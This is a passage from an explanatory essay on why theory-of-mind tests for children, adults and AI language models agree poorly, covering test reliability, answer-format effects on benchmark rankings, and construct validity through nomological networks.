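In practice, the tests may hardly agree. Kate Warnell and Elizabeth Redcay gave a varied set of tests to preschoolers, school-aged children and adults for *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood* (2019). Performance varied widely on every test, but the correlations between tests were minimal at every age. Osterhaus, Kristen-Antonow and colleagues write in *Advanced scaling and modeling of children's theory of mind competencies* that the young children's false-belief scores in this study were not significantly related to their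 understanding of hidden emotions, or to their results on faux pas stories and the "eyes" test. In the "eyes" test, people judge what someone is feeling from a picture of their eyes.

Scores on two theory of mind tests may agree for reasons that have nothing to do with minds. In *Predictive context biases binocular rivalry in children and adults*, 89 people took the eyes test and answered questions about strange stories, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.42. But the eyes test also correlated at 0.35 with control stories about physical events, so much of the agreement could reflect attention, general intelligence or age, since the sample mixed children and adults. Navarro (2022), in *What is theory of mind?*, describes a similar concern that these tests may not capture a single ability and may be related to general cognitive ability instead.

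Low correlations don't prove that theory of mind is several abilities, because noisy tests can't agree well with anything. The expected correlation between two tests is roughly

r = ρ√(R₁R₂)

where ρ is the correlation between the abilities they measure, and R₁ and R₂ are the tests' reliabilities, meaning how well each would correlate with a repeat of itself. If two abilities correlated at 0.8 but each test had a reliability of 0.5, the scores would correlate at only 0.4. A test that nearly everyone passes has a related problem, because there is little variation left to compare.

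Another possibility is that many of the tests don't measure theory of mind. In *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* (2020), Quesque and Rossetti argue that most of the classic tests can be passed without representing another person's mental state, and some without representing any mental state. This implies two criteria for a good test. Passing it should require thinking about mental states, and consulting only one's own should not be enough.

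Some AI benchmark questions seem to fail these criteria, including true-belief questions and some of CogToM's questions about emotions. The standard false-belief story meets the second criterion, but whether it meets the first depends on who takes the test, since a program could answer the kitchen stories by counting sentences.

In *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities, volume II*, Dowker and Frye (2025) write that researchers still debate how to define theory of mind and whether it is a single thing.

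### Do AI benchmarks agree?

Researchers can run the same check on AI benchmarks, with models in place of people. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked them. The benchmarks covered abilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and safety topics such as bias and the refusal of harmful requests, but none was a theory-of-mind benchmark.

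The results still give researchers studying theory of mind reason for caution. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with each other. Safety benchmarks said to measure the same thing often disagreed. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement better (coefficient 0.275) than a shared subject did (0.138). One multiple-choice refusal test, for example, ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with free-text answers.

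If answer format affects results on theory-of-mind benchmarks, BigToM and SimpleToM might agree partly because both offer two options, and both might disagree with FANToM partly because it requires lists as answers. To separate the effect of format from that of the mental state being tested, researchers would have to test many models on several mental states, each in several formats. *ToMChallenges* varied the format, but only for false beliefs and with three models.

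Even strong agreement between benchmarks would be hard to interpret, because newer and larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. Almost any two benchmarks will rank GPT-5 above Llama 2. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't correct for general ability. Researchers would need to show that theory-of-mind benchmarks agree with each other more than with, say, tests of mathematics.

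Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends specifying how an ability should relate to other abilities and to particular tasks before writing any test. A map of these expected relations is called a nomological network. For theory of mind, one prediction might be that false-belief scores rise with scores on irony and depend less on arithmetic. Researchers could then check the predictions without first deciding whether a model really has theory of mind.

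This method suits language models because testing one model on dozens of tasks is much easier than testing one person on them. But Freiesleben's main example is reasoning, for which psychologists already have a well-supported account of human abilities. Researchers have a much weaker account to start from for theory of mind, because the human tests agree so poorly with each other.

Warnell and Redcay's findings suggest that theory of mind tests can give conflicting results even for adults, who can attribute beliefs and emotions to others. Conflicting results between AI benchmarks are therefore not by themselves evidence that a model lacks theory of mind.

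A weak correlation between two tests means that the people who do best on one aren't reliably the people who do best on the other. A typical adult could still do well on both, so a weak correlation alone doesn't explain why a model would get nearly everything right on one test and nearly everything wrong on the other. Before researchers can call that pattern unusual, they need to know how people score on the same two tests under the same rules. Weak agreement also makes success harder to generalise. For example, GPT-4's 75% on Kosinski's false-belief tasks would be poor evidence that it can recognise a hidden emotion.
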